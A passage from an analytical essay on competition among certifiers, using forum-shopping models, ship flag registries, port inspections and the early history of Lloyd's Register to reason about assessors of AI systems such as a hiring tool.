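An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. A hundred developers each submit one system to a venue. Seventy of the systems are sound and always pass, and the other thirty are unsound. A strict venue fails an unsound system with probability 0.9, and a lax venue with probability 0.3. Both venues charge the same fee, each developer gets one attempt, and a failed system earns nothing. For now, no developer knows whether its own system is sound. If all hundred went to the strict venue, it would pass about three unsound systems and 73 per cent of all submissions. If they all went to the lax venue, it would pass about twenty-one unsound systems and 91 per cent of all submissions.

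A certified sound system is worth 100 to its buyer, while an unsound one costs its buyer 200. If buyers can see which venue is strict, they will pay what a certified system from that venue is worth on average. That comes to about 87.7 for a strict certificate and 30.8 for a lax one. A developer also has to allow for the chance of failing, so its expected return is:

Strict venue: 0.7 × 100 − 0.03 × 200 = 64

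Lax venue: 0.7 × 100 − 0.21 × 200 = 28

Developers choose the strict venue, even though it is more likely to fail them. The strict venue could charge up to 36 more than the lax one and developers would still choose it.

Suppose that buyers cannot tell the venues apart, so all certificates fetch one price. A developer has a 91 per cent chance of earning that price at the lax venue and a 73 per cent chance at the strict one. If everybody starts at the strict venue, the price is 87.7, and a single developer who moves to the lax venue can expect 79.8 instead of 64. Others will do the same. As more unsound systems reach the market, buyers will pay less, until the price falls to 30.8 and every developer can expect only 28. A developer that returned to the strict venue alone could expect even less, 22.5. All the developers would have been better off if they had stayed at the strict venue, but none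 of them can restore the old price alone.

In a third version, buyers can see strictness perfectly well but the harm falls on outsiders. Each unsound hiring tool does 280 of damage to rejected applicants and is still worth 80 to the employer, who gets a quick shortlist. The net effect on everyone is the same as before, since 80 − 280 = −200. The developer's expected return, though, is now:

Strict venue: 0.7 × 100 + 0.03 × 80 = 72.4

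Lax venue: 0.7 × 100 + 0.21 × 80 = 86.8

The lax venue wins even though everybody knows it is lax. Liability could reverse this. If the buyer of an unsound system has to pay for more than 80 of the 280 in damage, or about 29 per cent, the system is worth less than nothing to the buyer and the strict venue wins.

Refusal could also reverse it. If a regulator rejected about 17 per cent of the lax venue's certificates at random, the expected return from that venue would drop to just under 72.4. Random refusal takes no skill, but most of the systems refused would be sound, and their developers could reasonably complain. To refuse only unsound systems, the regulator would have to find eighteen of the twenty-one that the lax venue let through, and for that it would need to be nearly as good an assessor as the strict venue.

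### When developers know what they are selling

Calder may have a fair idea of whether Sift works. If developers know the quality of their own systems, they will choose venues differently.

In the first version, buyers can see how strict each venue is, and they bear the harm. A sound developer passes anywhere, so it wants the strict certificate, which fetches a higher price. An unsound developer is more likely to pass at the lax venue, but if only unsound developers go there, buyers will infer that its customers are unsound and stop buying from them. An unsound developer therefore does better at the strict venue, where it has a one-in-ten chance of passing, and the lax venue gets no customers. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, find the same pressure on a firm choosing who will review its new product: the maker of a bad product has to copy the maker of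 a good one or reveal that its product is bad.

When outsiders bear the harm, sound developers use the strict venue, where a certificate now fetches the full 100, and unsound developers use the lax one. Buyers know that a lax certificate means an unsound system, but they will still pay 80 for it. An unsound developer can therefore expect 56 at the lax venue and only 10 at the strict one. Twenty-one unsound systems reach the market, as many as if the strict venue did not exist. Most certificates come from the strict venue, which could mislead an official who counted them, because the developers who went there would have passed anywhere. To give unsound developers a reason to move, the regulator would now have to refuse more than 82 per cent of lax certificates, rather than 17 per cent.

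*Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) derives a similar split from the certifiers' own interests, using a model applied to credit ratings. One certifier sets a high standard and its rival sets the minimum. If their standards were close, either could take the other's clients by charging a slightly lower fee, so both gain by keeping their standards apart. Such a market can settle into two stable tiers, with no race to the top or the bottom.

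If buyers cannot tell how strict each venue is, sound developers pick whichever is cheaper or quicker, and unsound ones pick the lax venue. Every certificate then fetches 30.8. A sound developer would get 87.7 if buyers could tell the venues apart, so it has a strong reason to help them, perhaps by publishing its full test results. Unsound developers would prefer that everyone show only a plain badge. They also gain the most from repeated attempts. An unsound system that goes to three strict assessors one after another has a 27 per cent chance of passing at least once, if the assessors decide independently and the failures stay secret.

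### Certifiers with interests of their own

The worked example takes each venue's strictness as given. Economists have also studied how much a certifier would choose to reveal and whether it would keep its word.

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that learns the quality of a seller's product and then decides what to tell buyers. In some markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade. Buyers are suspicious of uncertified products, so sellers will pay for a certificate even if it contains little information. Competition can lead to full disclosure instead, because sellers of good products can switch to a certifier that reveals more. Fazeli adds that the competing certifiers in Lizzeri's model make no profit.

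This is a race to the top, but it assumes that certifiers apply the rule they announce. The assumption matters less for the monopolist because, as *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out, nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier whose certificates reveal nothing. Informative certificates create a reason to bribe the certifier for a false one.

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, allows for that temptation. In his model, a certifier can take a bribe to give a product top marks and also save the cost of testing it. One of his examples is from 2002, when the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after learning that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease. Buyers in the model discover a product's quality when they use it and never again trust a certifier that has lied to them, so the certifier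 must weigh a single bribe against all its future fees.

Quality in the model runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a buyer who knew a product's quality would pay exactly that much for it. If the certifier charges a fee *p*, only sellers with quality above 2*p* find honest certification worth buying, so a fraction 1 − 2*p* of sellers buy it. Each test costs *c*, which makes the certifier's average honest profit (1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) per period. A seller with a poor product would get *p* for it uncertified and 1 with a false top mark, so it will pay a bribe of up to 1 − *p*. Let *δ* be the value today of one pound of profit in the next period. If the certifier gets the full benefit of the bribe, honesty pays when

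*δ*(1 − 2*p*)(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1 − *p*.

The left side is the present value of future honest profits and the right side is the largest bribe. If testing is free, a monopolist's most profitable fee is 0.25, which earns it an honest profit of 0.125 per period. The largest bribe is 0.75, so the certifier stays honest if it values its future at six or more periods' profit. If competition pushes the fee down to 0.05, it must value its future at about twenty-one periods' profit to stay honest. If two certifiers both charge 0.25 and share the work equally, each must value its future at twelve periods of its own profit, because it earns half as much per period but can take the same bribe.

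Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees, sometimes higher than a monopolist would otherwise choose, because a higher fee also reduces the largest bribe that sellers will offer. Price competition ends with a single certifier, which charges the lowest fee at which buyers can trust it. After the accounting scandal at Enron, American law separated auditing from consulting so that auditors would have less reason to please their clients. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because it also removes future income that an auditor would lose by being dishonest.

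Lizzeri and Strausz differ about competition largely because they differ about whether a certifier can lie. Lizzeri assumes it cannot, so rivals compete by telling buyers more, while Strausz assumes it can, so competition reduces the profits that keep it honest. But Strausz's result depends on buyers detecting every false certificate once they have used the product, and he acknowledges that imperfect detection would need a more complicated theory. Buyers of AI assurance often cannot tell whether it was sound even after use. His case for a single certifier is weaker there, because the risk of losing large profits may not deter a monopolist from lying if nobody can catch it.

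Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse how the owner of a technology chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they favour owners over users. The chosen certifier studies the technology and may demand changes, such as a lower price, before approving it. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but users take its approval more seriously. In Gill and Sgroi's summary, the owner prefers the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users to adopt. Users need less persuading when the technology is more attractive, so its owner can choose a friendlier certifier and concede less.

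A developer who shops for a friendly assessor may have a good product. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found evidence of this among bodies that set technical standards, where better standards tended to go with bodies friendlier to the sponsor. Lerner and Tirole also found that regulation cannot improve on private choices when a technology is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the technology is more attractive. But the users they consider adopt a technology for what it does for them, so the conclusion is much less reassuring for a product like Sift, which can serve its users well and harm the people it rejects.

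Gill and Sgroi change three of Lerner and Tirole's assumptions. In their model, the seller knows its product's quality, the test can make mistakes, and the seller can adjust its price after the result. The seller then picks either the toughest test or the softest. The toughest test also fails more good products, so even a seller with a good product takes a risk by choosing it. The seller does better with the toughest test when buyers are sceptical and know little about the product, and with the softest when buyers are already well disposed or well informed.

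They illustrate this with Microsoft, which gave an early preview of Windows 7 to a blogger known for liking its products, at a time when buyers already knew Windows well. Many PC owners had never played the game *Halo*, and for its PC version Microsoft invited a review site that had called the original one of the most overrated games of all time. By the same reasoning, Calder, which is unknown in the Netherlands, may have more to gain from a severe assessor than a company whose software Dutch supermarkets already use.

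## Open ship registries: states competing for ships

For about a century, shipowners have been able to choose which state oversees the safety of their ships. Every merchant ship on the high seas must fly a national flag, and the flag state must ensure that the ship is safe. Many states will register a ship for a fee, wherever its owner is from, and they compete for the business. For decades this competition looked like a race to the bottom. Most of the largest open registries now have better inspection records than some traditional maritime nations, but some of the worst ships avoid inspection altogether.

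### What a flag buys

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state must control the "administrative, technical and social matters" of its ships, wherever they are. In practice, this means surveying the hull and equipment, checking the officers' qualifications and inspecting the crew's living conditions. The state then issues certificates, or authorises private firms called classification societies to issue them. The flag state is the venue here, and the relying parties include ports, insurers and cargo owners.

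The Convention also requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but lets each state set its own conditions. A closed registry accepts only ships with some connection to the country, such as a local owner, while an open registry accepts foreign-owned ships. In Liberia, foreigners owned 1,904 of the 1,948 larger ships on the register, according to Gianni's *Real and Present Danger*, a 2008 report for the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) and the conservation group WWF.

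Panama's registry got its start from American shipowners. In 1922 two cruise ships moved to it, which let them serve alcohol during Prohibition, though cheaper crews and lighter inspections probably mattered more. When American law barred American ships from war zones in 1939, owners again used Panama's registry to keep trading. After the war Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, set up a Liberian registry as an alternative. A New York company handled the registrations, and Liberia was to receive a share of the profits.

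Owners could save a great deal. In one example from the early 1960s, the crew of a medium-sized tanker cost $1,200 a day under the American flag and $280 under a foreign one. Open registries also charged little or no tax on a ship's income, only a registration fee and an annual fee based on tonnage. Liberia's fleet was large enough that these fees earned it between $18 million and $24 million a year in the 1980s, about a tenth of its national income. Liberia therefore had a strong reason to accept more ships, and would suffer little if one ran aground on another country's coast.

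The Liberian-registered tankers *Torrey Canyon* and *Amoco Cadiz* spilled 110,000 tons of oil in 1967 and 220,000 tons in 1978, respectively. Unions already called registries like Liberia's "flags of convenience", and such disasters helped make the term a byword for unsafe ships. But loss rates did not divide neatly between open and other registries. In the late 1970s, allowing for the size, age and type of ship, Panama and Cyprus had very high loss rates and Liberia a fairly high one. Greece and South Korea, which were not open registries, did about as badly as Panama, while Singapore, which was open at the time, did about as well as Britain.

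Liberia began to improve before foreign ports put organised pressure on it. It started its own inspection service in 1971 and by 1982 had more than 200 inspectors in over 150 ports. It also stopped accepting most ships more than twenty years old. Public embarrassment may have been enough to prompt these changes, at least in a registry with a large income to protect.

### How ports check another country's certificates

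A country can't run another country's registry, but it can inspect foreign ships in its own harbours, a practice called port state control. In January 1982 a group of maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU, under which they share inspection work and results. The group now has 28 members, including Canada and most of coastal Europe, although it suspended Russia in 2022.

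A ship approaching Rotterdam has a risk profile in a database shared by the Paris MoU's members, which takes account of its type, age, flag, managing company and past inspections. The profile determines when the ship is next due for inspection. According to the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due five to six months after its last inspection in the region, a standard-risk ship after ten to twelve months, and a low-risk ship after two to three years. The port may inspect a ship during this window and must inspect one that arrives after the window has closed.

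An inspector goes aboard, checks the certificates and looks over the ship, including the engine room and the crew's quarters. If anything suggests a serious problem, the inspector examines the ship in more detail. High-risk ships get a longer inspection in any case, with two inspectors if possible. The owner has to correct any faults. If they are serious enough, the inspector detains the ship in port until the owner has repaired it or has permission to take it to a repair yard.

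The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections during the year. Inspectors found at least one fault in 9,879 of them, often with fire doors, and detained 688 ships. The ports also banned 19 ships, up from 15 in 2024 and 11 in 2023.

From July 2027, the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) will require ports to ban a ship after its third detention within three years if it flies a poorly performing flag, or within two years if it flies any other. A first ban lasts at least three months, a second at least twelve, and later ones can be permanent.

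A ban applies in every EU port, so an owner cannot escape it by finding a more lenient one. Otherwise ports, which also compete for ships, might have started their own race to the bottom. The rules still have gaps. For example, a port need not count a failure to inspect a ship as a missed inspection if the ship calls only at night or too briefly for a proper inspection, although the port must make some arrangement for ships that regularly come at night.

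### Black, grey and white

The Paris MoU also uses the inspections to judge flags. It adds up three years of results for each flag and places it on a white, grey or black list. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections do not get a place on any of them. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) gives two limits:

black limit = *Np* + 0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

white limit = *Np* − 0.5 − *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))

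Here *N* is the number of inspections and *p* is the yardstick, a detention rate that the members have set at 7 per cent. *Np* is the number of detentions a flag would have if it matched the yardstick. The square root measures how much that number would normally vary by chance. Multiplying it by *z*, which is 1.645, gives a margin wide enough that a flag matching the yardstick would have only about a 5 per cent chance of landing on the black list. The 0.5 is a small correction, needed because detentions come in whole numbers.

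With 100 inspections, *Np* is 7 and the square root is about 2.55, which multiplied by 1.645 gives 4.2. The limits are then 11.7 and 2.3. By the formula, a flag with twelve or more detentions is black, one with three to eleven is grey, and one with two or fewer is white.

The margin for luck shrinks as a proportion of inspections when there are more of them. With 1,000 inspections, the limits are about 83.8 and 56.2 detentions. A flag with a 5 per cent detention rate would be grey after 100 inspections and white after 1,000. This is statistically reasonable, because a larger sample gives better evidence, but the results can look odd. South Korea is on the current grey list with 9 detentions in 219 inspections, a rate of 4.1 per cent. Panama is on the white list with a rate of 5.9 per cent, because inspectors visited its ships 5,731 times.

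The 7 per cent yardstick is also generous. The note describes white-listed flags as significantly better than average, but the average detention rate over the three years was about 4 per cent. Detentions rose from 2.94 per cent of inspections in 2020 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, yet the Paris MoU describes the spread of flags across the three lists as largely stable. The formula also does not adjust for ship type. In 2025, inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 per cent of inspections and container ships in 2.0 per cent, so a flag that registers mostly old cargo ships will look worse than an equally careful one that registers mostly container ships.

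High, medium and low performance lists will replace the three colours in July 2027. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes the new method for rating organisations that certify ships on behalf of flags, and says it will be consistent with the method for flags. An organisation will rate as high if its detention rate is below the overall average, and as low if its rate is at least twice the average. If the same thresholds had applied to flags in 2023–25, Panama and Liberia would both have been in the middle group. Their ships could no longer have qualified as low-risk, and would have faced inspection at least once a year instead of once every three years. A drawback of using a moving average is that the standard falls if ships everywhere get worse.

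### What a bad flag costs its customers

A poor listing makes a flag more expensive to use, whatever the registry charges, because it can lead to more frequent inspections. Suppose a fifteen-year-old bulk carrier trades regularly with Europe and an inspector once found seven faults on it. Under the risk profile that applies from July 2027, it gets one point for its type, one for its age and one for the faults. Five points make a ship high-risk, so with a good flag it is a standard ship, due for inspection once a year. A flag from the low list adds two points, which makes the ship high-risk and due for inspection every six months.

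Assume the ship is in bad condition and has a 20 per cent chance of detention at each inspection. If it earns £15,000 a day and each detention lasts four days, the expected loss is £12,000 a year under the good flag and £24,000 under the bad one. The bad flag would have to be at least £12,000 a year cheaper to be worth using. Bans make a much bigger difference. Over three years, the ship's chance of a third detention, which would lead to a ban, is about 10 per cent under the bad flag and less than 1 per cent under the good one, ignoring any extra inspections. A three-month ban could cost it £1.35 million if it had no other work.

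For a well-kept ship with a 2 per cent chance of detention, the expected loss rises by only £1,200 a year, and a ban is very unlikely under either flag. Owners of poorly kept ships therefore have the most to gain from a good flag, but a good registry ought to turn them away, because accepting too many raises its detention rate and harms all its other customers.

The International Chamber of Shipping's *Request for Comments Concerning Order of Investigation* (2025) adds that companies study public inspection results before trusting a ship with valuable cargo, and that a flag's record can raise a ship's insurance premiums. The Chamber, which represents shipowners, maintains that owners choose a flag mainly for its quality and reputation, ahead of registration costs. Owners have an obvious interest in saying so, but the cost of delay makes the claim plausible for ships that call at strict ports.

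### A race to the middle

DeSombre (2006), in *Flagging Standards*, concluded that registries were competing to offer intermediate standards. States, international organisations and unions had made it costly to run a substandard ship by keeping such ships out of ports or refusing to handle them, and open registries raised their standards in response. Meanwhile, traditional maritime countries were losing ships, and some, including France and Norway, set up second registries with somewhat looser rules to win them back.

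The "race to the middle" that Magnuson describes among American states came from states copying one another's laws. The one DeSombre describes in shipping had different causes. Open registries raised their standards because outsiders could exclude their ships, and traditional registries lowered theirs because shipowners could leave. If outsiders had been unable to exclude ships, only the downward pressure would have remained.

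The current figures broadly fit DeSombre's account. According to the Chamber, the six largest open registries are Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Singapore, Malta and the Bahamas, which together have about 60 per cent of the world fleet. Their records in the Paris MoU region for 2023–25 appear below, with two traditional flags and the three worst flags on the black list for comparison.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
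|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1,727 | 27 | 1.6% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
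| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

Four of the six flags are better than average, and Liberia and Panama are worse. The ten flags on the black list together account for about 5 per cent of inspections and 20 per cent of detentions. The market has split into a respectable tier with most of the ships and a very bad tier with a small number, much as Fazeli's model of two certifiers would predict.

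Detentions measure what inspectors find, not safety itself. *15 Years of Shipping Accidents*, a report for WWF by Butt, Johnson and colleagues, looked at losses directly. It drew on worldwide casualty statistics for 1997 to 2011, port inspection records, and interviews with six experts, including some from an insurer and an accident investigation branch. It found that accidents had fallen relative to the size of the fleet, and cited a casualty survey that recorded an 18 per cent drop in the number of accidents. Poorly performing flags still had more than their share of losses, but so did old ships and general cargo ships.

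Butt and colleagues credit port inspections for some of the improvement, along with electronic charts and other technology. They can't tell how much each contributed, because their study compares totals over time and has no group of similar ships that escaped inspection. Badly run flags also tend to attract old cargo ships, so some of the losses associated with a flag may be due to the ships' age. Butt and colleagues also warn that different bodies record accidents differently. The study is decent evidence that shipping became safer while open registries grew, but weaker evidence that port inspections were the reason.

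### Owners and unions

Shipowners consider the argument about open registries settled. The International Chamber of Shipping's *When assessing the quality of a flag State's performance* (2026) calls the high standards of countries such as Liberia "an incontrovertible fact" and objects to the phrase "flag of convenience". It accepts that there were serious concerns in the 1990s, and attributes the improvement since then to port inspections and to audits of flag states by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

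The audits deserve less credit than the inspections. They became compulsory in 2016, and the Paris MoU requires evidence of one before it will treat a flag's ships as low-risk. But the flag only has to have undergone an audit, and a weak administration can do that and remain weak. The Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List*, which covers the Asia-Pacific region, includes five audited countries among its low performers: Gambia, Iran, Mongolia, Djibouti and São Tomé and Príncipe. The audits are also hard for outsiders to follow. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2026) treats them as a neutral indicator because the public data on them varies. The amended EU directive replaces the audit criterion for low-risk ships with one based on whether the flag state has ratified the main international conventions.

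The ITF counts a ship's flag as a flag of convenience if the people who really own and control the ship are in a different country, however well the ship does in inspections. Malta, Cyprus and the second registries of France and Germany all qualify by this test. The Chamber says the test is subjective and points out that the ITF earns money from its campaign. Owners who want to avoid boycotts by dockers sign wage agreements that may include payments to the ITF or its member unions. The Chamber also has a financial interest, since its members own the ships.

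The unions mainly worry about who answers for a ship when something goes wrong. Gianni describes the *Erika*, a Maltese tanker that sank off France in 1999. Investigators could not trace its owner, who eventually came forward voluntarily, and Malta took no responsibility. Malta now has one of the better inspection records, but a low detention rate does not show who owns a ship or whether its flag state would pay for an accident.

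The evidence on wages partly supports the owners. In autumn 2024 the Paris MoU inspected 3,863 ships in a campaign focused on crews' pay and employment contracts, and detained only 30 over these issues. Inspectors can check whether sailors have received the wages in their contracts, but cannot rule that those wages are too low. The Chamber also says that sailors from developing countries often earn more on open-registry ships under ITF agreements than on ships flagged in their own countries. If so, the union campaign that the Chamber criticises is part of the reason.

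### What changed, and for which ships

For ships that trade with strict ports, inspection has created most of the conditions for a race to the top. These ports can and do refuse ships. The next inspection may expose a bad certificate before it leads to a wreck. Inspection results are published, so a cargo owner can look up a flag's record without having to judge its surveyors. Large registries also risk losing business if their listing falls. Liberia's income, for example, depends on thousands of ships whose owners could leave.

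Flag states still suffer little when one of their ships sinks far away, but the decision to accept or reject a ship's certificates now rests partly with port states, whose beaches are at risk. Port states do not bear all of the harm, since a sailor who dies in a fire at sea may come from a country that had no say in the ship's registration or inspection.

These changes apply only to what inspectors check. *Open registries as an enabler of maritime sanctions evasion* (Watterson, Osborne and Grant, 2020) examines another duty of registries, keeping out ships that break international sanctions. Of the ships that the US Treasury had put on its sanctions list by September 2019, 88 per cent were flying an open registry's flag when they were listed. Open registries have about 70 per cent of the world's tonnage, which suggests that they attract more than their share of sanctioned ships. The comparison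 is rough because it sets a share of ships against a share of tonnage and leaves out Iranian-flagged ships, which the US sanctions automatically.

The individual cases are more damning. In 2016 Tanzania registered nearly 50 ships with links to North Korea, some of which were already on UN or American sanctions lists. In 2017 Panama registered the *Hua Fu*, whose owner was based in Pyongyang. Watterson and colleagues blame the competition between registries for customers. Checking a ship's history takes staff and costly tracking software, and asking who really owns it puts off owners who value secrecy. Some countries also hire private companies to run their registries, and the company and the government may not share the information that would expose a sanctioned ship.

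Panama is on the current white list, which is consistent with the *Hua Fu* affair because port inspectors check equipment such as fire doors and lifeboats. A registry that wants to please both inspectors and secretive owners can therefore be strict about equipment and lax about ownership. Competition can raise a venue's standards on one matter while lowering them on another.

### Ships that avoid strict ports

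Since the G7 countries and their allies imposed sanctions on Russia, a "shadow fleet" has grown outside the normal trade. The Paris MoU warns that these ships may be substandard and may pass along its members' coasts without calling at their ports. The usual inspections miss ships that don't call, but a spill from one of the fleet's tankers could still pollute those coasts.

Detention statistics cannot show how bad these ships are. A flag's record covers only the ships that inspectors board, so it could stay good while the rest of the fleet deteriorated. Gambia has the worst record on the Tokyo list, with 19 detentions in 56 inspections. In the Paris region, where Gambia has too few inspections to be listed, inspectors boarded Gambian ships only eight times in 2025 and detained none. Of the 83 Paris MoU inspections of Russian-flagged ships over 2023–25, only four were in 2025.

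Other ports do inspect some of the ships that avoid western Europe. Black Sea ports detained ships in 6.78 per cent of inspections in 2025, the highest rate since 2007, according to the International Institute of Marine Surveying's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. The war between Russia and Ukraine makes it hard to tell how much of this high rate is due to worse ships.

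Some ships go further and sail under a false flag, using registration papers that the country named on them never authorised. A fraudulent registry has no listing to protect and can reopen under another country's name if exposed. Unlike ordinary cargo owners, a shadow tanker's customers want oil that others refuse to carry, and they may prefer a registry that makes no checks. Making quality more visible would only help them find the laxest flag.

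The US Federal Maritime Commission opened an inquiry into flags of convenience in 2025 to find out whether some countries' registration practices put American ships or trade at a disadvantage. It wants to identify good practices as well as harmful ones, and its concerns include fraudulent registration and "dark" fleets. In response, the International Chamber of Shipping objected to the Commission's description of the ITF as a standard-setting organisation, and urged it to judge flags by inspection results and compliance with international conventions. The Chamber also noted that American companies near Washington help run the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

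The Chamber accepts that fraudulent registration is a serious problem and that some new registries may be supporting the dark fleet. It wants the IMO to deal with them, and argues that only stronger enforcement, rather than a change in registry models, can stop ships that ignore the rules. This position is partly self-serving, because it would leave the large open registries alone, but it has some merit. Stricter American rules on flags would matter to owners who want to trade with the United States, but much less to the owner of a tanker that carries sanctioned oil between two countries that want the trade, because neither port has any reason to turn the tanker away.

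## Ship classification societies: certifiers competing for owners

Flag states delegate much of their surveying to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS). A shipowner chooses a society and pays it, much as Calder chooses and pays Northgate. Societies have competed on and off since 1799 and are probably the closest precedent for competing AI certifiers.

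### What a society certifies, and for whom

A classification society writes technical rules for the structure and upkeep of ships. Its surveyors check ships against these rules, and the society issues a certificate of class to those that comply. According to De Bruyne's *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies*, insurers, cargo owners, charterers and buyers rely on this certificate instead of inspecting the ship themselves. Societies also have a public role, in which they check ships against international safety conventions for flag states and are called recognised organisations.

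In theory an owner can do without class, but few can in practice. The Swedish Club, a marine insurer, ends a ship's cover without notice as soon as the ship loses class. A society can therefore stop a ship from trading by withdrawing its class, which is a much greater power than Northgate could use against Calder.

Insurers were the first to want classification. According to the University of Oxford's *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*, an eighteenth-century underwriter pricing a voyage had to inspect the ship himself or trust what others told him. In 1760 a group that met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society to inspect ships. From 1764 it published a book that graded each ship's hull and equipment, and the best grade became known as A1. Subscriptions to the book paid for the surveyors, as Lloyd's Register's *Brief history* explains, and shipbuilders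 paid nothing to have a ship included.

The relying parties were thus paying the assessor, and they had good reason to want it to be strict. Underwriters lost money when a ship sank, and they usually heard about it fairly soon. But they had insured the ship or its cargo, so they did not bear the loss when sailors drowned.

### Two registers in London

Eleven men ran the society, nearly all of them underwriters. They kept the book secret and fined subscribers who showed it to outsiders. They suspected shipowners of lying about the age and repair of their ships, and owners sometimes did. Owners thought the underwriters graded ships to suit themselves.

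In 1797 the society changed its rules so that a ship built in London could stay in the first class, A1, for thirteen years, while an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. More than 40 per cent of that year's new ships came from outside London. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Researching the Earliest Registers* calls the rule "arbitrary discrimination", and adds that no amount of repair could return a ship to A1 once it was over age. Some owners built new ships just to have the top grade, which wasted timber and left too many ships for the available cargo. The underwriters' rule was strict but inaccurate, because it graded ships by their age and where they were built instead of their condition.

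Shipowners and their allies responded with their own register, first published in 1799. It was known as the Red Book, and the underwriters' register as the Green Book. In 1800 the Red Book had 125 subscribers and the Green Book had 233. A year later the Red Book listed more ships than the Green Book, although most ships appeared in both. At first, competition worked as its supporters would hope. The underwriters withdrew some of their less controversial changes, and in 1810 they cut their price to match the Red Book's.

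Users of both registers complained that standards varied from port to port and that nobody supervised the surveyors properly, but neither side dealt with these complaints. Users also suspected both registers of grading ships for political reasons. In 1829 the underwriters admitted they had lost an average of £500 a year for twenty years. By 1833 they had 163 subscribers. The Red Book had 75, and shipowners were keeping it going with their own money.

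The Oxford study concludes that competition made classification less accurate, but its evidence is mostly subscriptions and complaints. Testing that conclusion would require knowing how often each book's A1 ships sank. The figures are better evidence that competition left both registers too poor to improve. In Strausz's model, price competition takes away the future profits that keep a certifier honest, and in this case it also took away the money for surveyors.

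The two registers merged in 1834, on the advice of a committee of inquiry. The new Lloyd's Register had a governing committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, so no group had a majority. It charged most subscribers three guineas a year, compared with the ten the underwriters had charged. It attracted 721 subscribers, about three times as many as the two old registers combined.

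The society also stopped relying on the old grades. Surveyors had to re-examine every existing ship before its full details could appear in the register, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* records that from 1839 the society removed ships that had not been surveyed since 1834. Owners could now regain a high grade by repairing their ships, and surveyors began to inspect ships during construction.

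### Keeping surveyors honest

Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Lists of Surveyors* records 63 surveyors in 1834, only 13 of whom worked exclusively for the society. *Local knowledge, global change* (Jones, 2023) traces the early surveyors through staff records, newspapers and wills, and finds that most stayed in one port for their whole surveying career, often where they already lived. One had been a shipbuilder in Sunderland. The surveyor at Plymouth left his wife shares in ships, although the society did not allow surveyors to own any.

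The society paid most of these surveyors £150 to £200 a year, when a skilled worker in the city earned about £50, presumably to make bribes less tempting. In 1852 a head office committee checking on surveyors at the ports reported that the man at Stockton could not live as his position required on £100. From about 1850 the society also moved surveyors from port to port and raised their pay when they moved. Henry Boolds, for example, started on £150 in 1855 and finished on £700. The Oxford study suggests that these moves began with the first surveyors after the merger, but the staff records that Jones used show that most of those men never moved.

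In 1855 the society decided to replace David Crighton, its surveyor at Dundee for twenty-one years, with someone who had the skills of a modern shipwright. More than fifty local shipowners met to defend him, and several insisted that he had never taken a bribe, but the society replaced him anyway. Shipowners may defend a surveyor because he is fair or because he is lenient, and it must have been hard to tell which from London. Jones thinks the policy of keeping surveyors at a distance had a drawback, because it cut them off from local people who understood the new steam and iron ships.

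Owners eventually became the paying clients. The key to the Lloyd's Register of 1896 lists non-payment of fees as one reason a ship might have lost its class. Owners were probably easier to charge than readers, since several people can share a book but each ship needs its own certificate.

Lloyd's Register could still stand up to owners. In 1874, to stop owners from overloading their ships, it made a minimum freeboard (the height of the deck above the waterline) a condition of class. When it suspended a steamer's class, the owners sued and lost. The judge said the society's chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public". By 1888 the society classed 58 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. An owner who left in protest would have had few comparable societies to go to.

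The government learned in the same period that making a test compulsory can attract bad testers. Lloyd's Register began to require tests of ships' cables in 1862, and Parliament made such tests compulsory two years later. Less scrupulous testing firms soon appeared. In 1871 the law changed again, and the Board of Trade asked Lloyd's Register to do all the testing. Illinois could have the same problem with its compulsory audits of AI developers if it does not control who may carry them out.

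New rivals to Lloyd's Register kept appearing. Liverpool had its own register from 1835 to 1844, because local owners had bought cheap Canadian ships that Lloyd's Register did not think worth surveying. A second Liverpool register, for iron ships, started in 1862, and Scottish owners founded the British Corporation in 1890. The owners behind both of these complained that Lloyd's Register made them use more metal than a sound ship needed, and a British Corporation design could save many tons of steel. Owners who prefer a less demanding certifier may therefore be right about the engineering. The British Corporation and Lloyd's Register merged in 1949.

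### Changing society to avoid repairs

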